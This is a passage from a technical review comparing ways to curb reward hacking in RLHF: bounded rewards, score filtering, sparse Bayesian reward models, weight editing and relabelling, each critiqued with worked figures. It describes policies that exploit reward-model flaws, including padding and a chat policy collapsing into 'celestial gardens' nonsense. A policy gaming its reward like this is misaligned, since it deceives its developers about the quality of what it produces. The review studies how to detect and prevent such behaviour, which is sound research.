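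Yan and colleagues also argue that, in a long training run, scores that are too low do less harm than scores that are too high. DVPO takes the opposite approach in the critic, suppressing low estimates and preserving high ones. When Egashira and colleagues planted errors, false rejections mostly delayed learning, which supports Yan and colleagues' argument.

### Bounded rewards

Preference As Reward, the method proposed in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaces the raw score with the probability that the reward model would prefer the policy's response to one from the starting model:

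$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

Here $y_{\text{ref}}^1,\dots,y_{\text{ref}}^M$ are responses from the starting model. The researchers normally used ten per prompt, but one worked about as well. With a single reference response, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.95 as a response's score goes from equal to the reference's to 3 points above it. Going from 3 to 6 points above adds only another 0.045, so the policy gains little from raising a score that is already high.

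The sigmoid never changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. A padding bonus of 0.4 adds 0.10 to the final score of a response whose reward equals the reference's, and 0.015 if the response is already three points ahead. In both cases, the padded response still scores higher than an equally good one without padding.

The table compares several changes to the reward in the Gemma2-2B experiment. It gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, both after one pass through the prompts and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

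| Method | Change to the reward | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Clipping | Limits scores to one standard deviation from a running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| Min-max | Rescales scores to between 0 and 1 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| Preference As Reward | Applies the sigmoid | 70.8 | 69.4 |

Preference As Reward prevented the collapse but did not improve on the best policy that ordinary PPO reached during training. Like VRPO, it mainly makes it less important when training stops. Unlike WARM and min-max scaling, it also remained stable over a second pass.

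The researchers suggest that inflated scores harm the critic as well as the policy. In their explanation, large rewards make the returns more variable, so the critic fits them poorly, and its errors produce unstable advantages and overly aggressive updates. This could have happened in their runs because they used λ = 0.95, which lets the critic's errors reach the policy.

The evidence for this explanation is weak, however. They show that the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with bounded rewards, but dividing every reward by ten would cut a squared-error loss by a factor of 100 even if the critic were no better. Their theorem bounds the variance of the returns by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite at the discount factor of 1 that they used. (A single final reward between 0 and 1 does have a variance of at most 0.25.)

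They also saw no reward hacking with GRPO, which they attribute to its lack of a critic. But GRPO collapsed sooner than PPO in the VRPO dialogue experiment. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which could explain its stability in their results.

Bounding the rewards may work partly by strengthening the KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 0.005, and shrinking the rewards without changing it gives the penalty more relative weight. Min-max scaling, which shrinks rewards without flattening high scores, also avoided a collapse during the first pass. One could test the critic's role directly by bounding only its training targets, converting its predictions back to the original scale, and leaving the policy's reward unchanged.

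### Filtering unreliable scores

Policy filtration (PF-PPO) keeps the reward model but trains on only some of its scores. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* that a reward model for programming was more reliable when its scores were high or low than when they were moderate. Their method samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by score and picks which to use for PPO. One version picks the top response half the time and one of the others at random the rest of the time. Another picks the top or the bottom response with equal probability.

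To choose a version, they measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in true correctness that a straight-line function of the reward explains. They first grouped responses with similar rewards and averaged each group, so these $R^2$ values overstate how well a reward predicts the correctness of a single response. The table shows $R^2$ for the starting policy and the percentage of programming problems that each trained 7-billion-parameter model solved.

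| Responses used | $R^2$ | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Top only | 0.454 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Top or random | 0.922 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Top or bottom | 0.952 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Training on the top response alone did worst. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning also needs bad responses for contrast. The two better filters brought small absolute gains. On LeetCode, which has 160 problems, the first led to five more solved problems and the second to one more. Each score also comes from whichever of five checkpoints did best on that same benchmark.

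The higher $R^2$ does not by itself show that extreme scores are more reliable. Suppose rewards of −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, and true quality equals the reward plus an error with variance 0.1 at every level. $R^2$ is then 0.87. Dropping the responses with reward 0 raises it to 0.91, and keeping only those with reward 1 lowers it to 0, although the reward model is equally reliable at all three levels. The paper also gives a second $R^2$ for the top-or-random filter on the starting policy, 0.841, which is lower than the $R^2$ without filtering.

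The mathematics results suggest that part of the benefit does not come from removing reward errors. On Ape210K, a set of Chinese school problems, filtering raised the score from 84.1% to 86.2% with a learned reward model, and from 82.1% to 83.8% with an automatic check of the final answer, which leaves few errors to filter out. Both baselines used PPO with one response per prompt, so sampling several responses may account for much of the gain.

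### Are very high scores reliable or suspicious?

PF-PPO relies on the highest scores, while in Preference As Reward they are a warning sign. The two findings are compatible because they come from different policies. Zhang and colleagues tested the starting policy and two later ones from an ordinary PPO run on programming. Without filtering, $R^2$ was 0.886 at the start, 0.907 in the middle and 0.876 at the end, so the reward model remained informative throughout. The run had also made the policy better at programming, with no sign of collapse.

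*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* followed a chat policy until it collapsed. Hacking began when the average proxy reward passed about 6. The researchers also compared the reward model's implied preference for the policy's responses with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed at first, but the policy's win rate with DeepSeek-V3 fell once the implied preference exceeded 0.8, a reward lead of about 1.4 points. By the end, the policy answered a request for a presentation outline about computer chips with ornate nonsense about "cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens".

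A high score can therefore become less reliable during training even if the reward model doesn't change. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's responses are excellent and score 3, one in 10,000 is nonsense that scores 6, and the rest score less than 3. Only about 0.1% of the responses that score at least 3 are nonsense. If training raises the share of nonsense to 90% of all responses, at least 90% of those high-scoring responses are nonsense.

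This also shows a risk in filtering by rank. With ten responses per prompt, uniform sampling would pick the nonsense response a tenth of the time. PF-PPO would pick it half the time, because it ranks first whenever it appears. Filtering may help while the top scores are accurate but speed up hacking once they become inaccurate, so a developer would need to recheck the scores against true quality as the policy changes. This is easy for programs with tests but harder for open-ended conversation.

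### Making the reward model depend on fewer features

Duan and colleagues' Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) changes how the network turns text into a score. An ordinary reward model multiplies a long list of features by learned weights, either of which can be negative. BNRM uses

$$R(x,y)=\theta(x,y)^{\top}\Phi, \qquad \theta \ge 0,\ \Phi \ge 0$$

where θ measures how strongly each factor is present in the response and Φ is the weight of each factor across all responses. Both are random quantities that the network estimates, and its training loss adds a small KL charge for estimates that stray from a prior distribution favouring few active factors. This resembles VRPO's bottleneck, but BNRM learns from human comparisons, while VRPO's critic learns from the scores of a flawed reward model.

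On 40,000 comparisons, BNRM raised a 2-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs from 68.8% to 74.2%. Averaging three ordinary reward models gave 69.9%. When Duan and colleagues reversed a quarter of the training labels, BNRM's gain was about the same, from 66.0% to 71.8%. But they trained BNRM with five times the baseline's learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

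BNRM only partly reduced length bias. On pairs where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but the model picked the right answer only about 36% of the time, up from 34%. Sparsity favours factors that explain many human choices, and length can be one of them.

In a best-of-n test with up to 405 responses per prompt, a separate gold model scored BNRM's choices higher than the ordinary reward model's, which showed over-optimisation. The PPO results are less clear. The paper reports that training two 8-billion-parameter policies against BNRM raised their average over eight benchmarks by 12.2 and 6.6 points, but averaging the individual scores in its table gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks, on reading comprehension and trivia, account for nearly all of the larger gain.

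Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of responses from one trained policy and its starting model. The trained policy won 51% of the comparisons and lost 31%. This shows improvement over the starting model, but not that BNRM produced a better policy than an ordinary reward model would have.

### Editing out known errors

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removes specific errors from a finished reward model without retraining it. It starts from pairs of responses that differ in one flaw, such as a missing caveat or a fake citation. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs. For the legal part, two attorneys prepared the sound answers, and a language model rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping the length and structure. Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of the benchmark's test pairs. Where the flawed answer left out necessary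 caveats, one of these models scored the sound answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

For each flaw, HARVE takes the pairs that fool the reward model and averages the difference between the features of the flawed and sound answers. This gives a direction in feature space. With $w$ for the weights of the reward model's last layer and $P$ for the projection onto all the directions found, the edit is

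$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1.0 to useful content and 0.8 to missing caveats, and the direction contains only missing caveats. At α = 1, the weight on missing caveats becomes 0. At α = 1.25, it becomes −0.2, so the model penalises them. If the direction instead contains 0.6 useful content and 0.8 missing caveats, the edit at α = 1 cuts the weight on useful content from 1.0 to 0.26.

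HARVE raised the average preference for sound answers across the eight models from 62% to 86% on the flaws it targeted, compared with 70% after fine-tuning on the same labelled pairs mixed with general data. These averages are calculated from each model's results, and the paper's text reports a slightly smaller gain for HARVE of 21.1 points. On the other flaws, performance rose in five models and fell by up to 1.9 points in three.

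Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited reward model. A policy trained this way might find other flaws, or other forms of the same flaw, that the edit does not cover.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for reward errors after the policy has learned to exploit them. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, responses that became much more common during training must have received a high reward. The method trains a network to pick out the trained policy's response from a set of the starting model's, which recovers an approximate reward function. It then splits this function into simpler features, finds those that are unusually strong in known examples of hacking, and fine-tunes the policy without them. The paper reports detecting hacked responses with over 90% precision. This could catch errors that no one anticipated when building the reward model,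 but someone still has to recognise the hacking first.

### New labels on the policy's own responses

Developers can retrain the reward model during training, using people's comparisons of the policy's latest responses. These comparisons provide information that no change to the critic can supply. In the earlier example, padding and a useful explanation earned the same extra 0.4, so people could tell them apart but the rewards alone could not. If labellers are indifferent between padded and short answers but choose the explained answer 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss pulls the padding bonus towards 0 and keeps the explanation bonus near 0.4.

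Large errors take few labels to detect. If a reward model wrongly scores one response 3 points above another, it predicts that people will prefer the first 95% of the time. If they actually prefer it half the time, about five comparisons are enough to put the two rates two standard errors apart. With a false lead of 0.4 points, the predicted rate is 60%, and detecting the error takes about 100 comparisons of responses that differ in the wrongly scored feature. A developer who doesn't know which feature to examine would need more.

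The InstructGPT and DeepSeek reports both describe updating the reward model on newer responses, but neither measures how much this alone reduces reward hacking. HARVE's fine-tuning baseline shows that a few new labels may not help much, although those labels came from prepared examples rather than from a policy in training. Labels also cannot correct errors that the labelers share with the reward model, and if training has made wrong answers more convincing, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, new labels might reinforce those errors.

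Retraining the reward model can also disrupt the critic. The zero point of reward-model scores is arbitrary, so retraining might raise every score by one point. The old critic would not predict this, so with λ below 1, the extra point would raise the advantages of tokens near the end of a response much more than those of earlier ones. Until the critic learns the new scores, training would favour choices that lead to shorter responses. Developers can avoid this by recentring the scores or by training the critic on the new scores before updating the policy.

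### Comparing repairs to the reward and the critic

The methods differ most in which errors they can reach and what information they need from outside the reward.

| Method | Errors it can reduce | Outside information | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Those that require moving far from the starting model | The starting model | A frozen copy of the starting model |
| Ensemble | Those that its members do not share | None | Several reward models or heads |
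| Preference As Reward | Those that produce very high scores | Responses from the starting model | At least one reference response per prompt |
| PF-PPO | Those concentrated in moderate scores | True scores, to choose and check the filter | Several responses per prompt |
| BNRM | Those tied to weak or inconsistent patterns in the comparisons | None | 1% to 8% more reward-model training time |
| HARVE | Those that someone has identified | Pairs of sound and flawed responses | Preparing the pairs |
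| New human labels | Those that labellers can recognise | New judgements | Labelling and retraining |
| More accurate critic | Random error | None | A network about as large as the policy |
| BSPO | Those on text unlike the reward model's training data | Which text is familiar | Little beyond PPO |

Few experiments directly compare repairing the reward model with repairing the value function. VRPO's bottleneck worked much better in the critic than in the reward model, but this comparison tested only one kind of reward repair. In the BSPO paper, BSPO beat a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. In a test by Ono and colleagues, however, a single run that reweighted the reward model's training data did better than BSPO. The experiments on Preference As Reward, PF-PPO and BNRM did not include a modified critic.

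A fair comparison would start every run from the same policy and preference data, and allow the same total computation and number of human labels. It would test each reward model, ordinary and repaired, with each critic, ordinary and modified. The modified critic is probably compensating for reward errors if it helps only with the ordinary reward model, and probably just improving learning if it helps equally with both.

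Each combination would need its own tuning of the KL coefficient, using only information available to a developer in practice. Running the test at both λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 would show how much of the critic's effect comes from replacing the reward with predictions. The researchers should report the gold reward at the best checkpoint as well as at the end, because several of these methods prevent a late collapse without producing a better policy than PPO reached before collapsing. They should also plant at least two known errors, such as a length bonus found throughout the preference data and a high score for text that never appears in it. BSPO should resist only the second, whereas new human labels could correct both.
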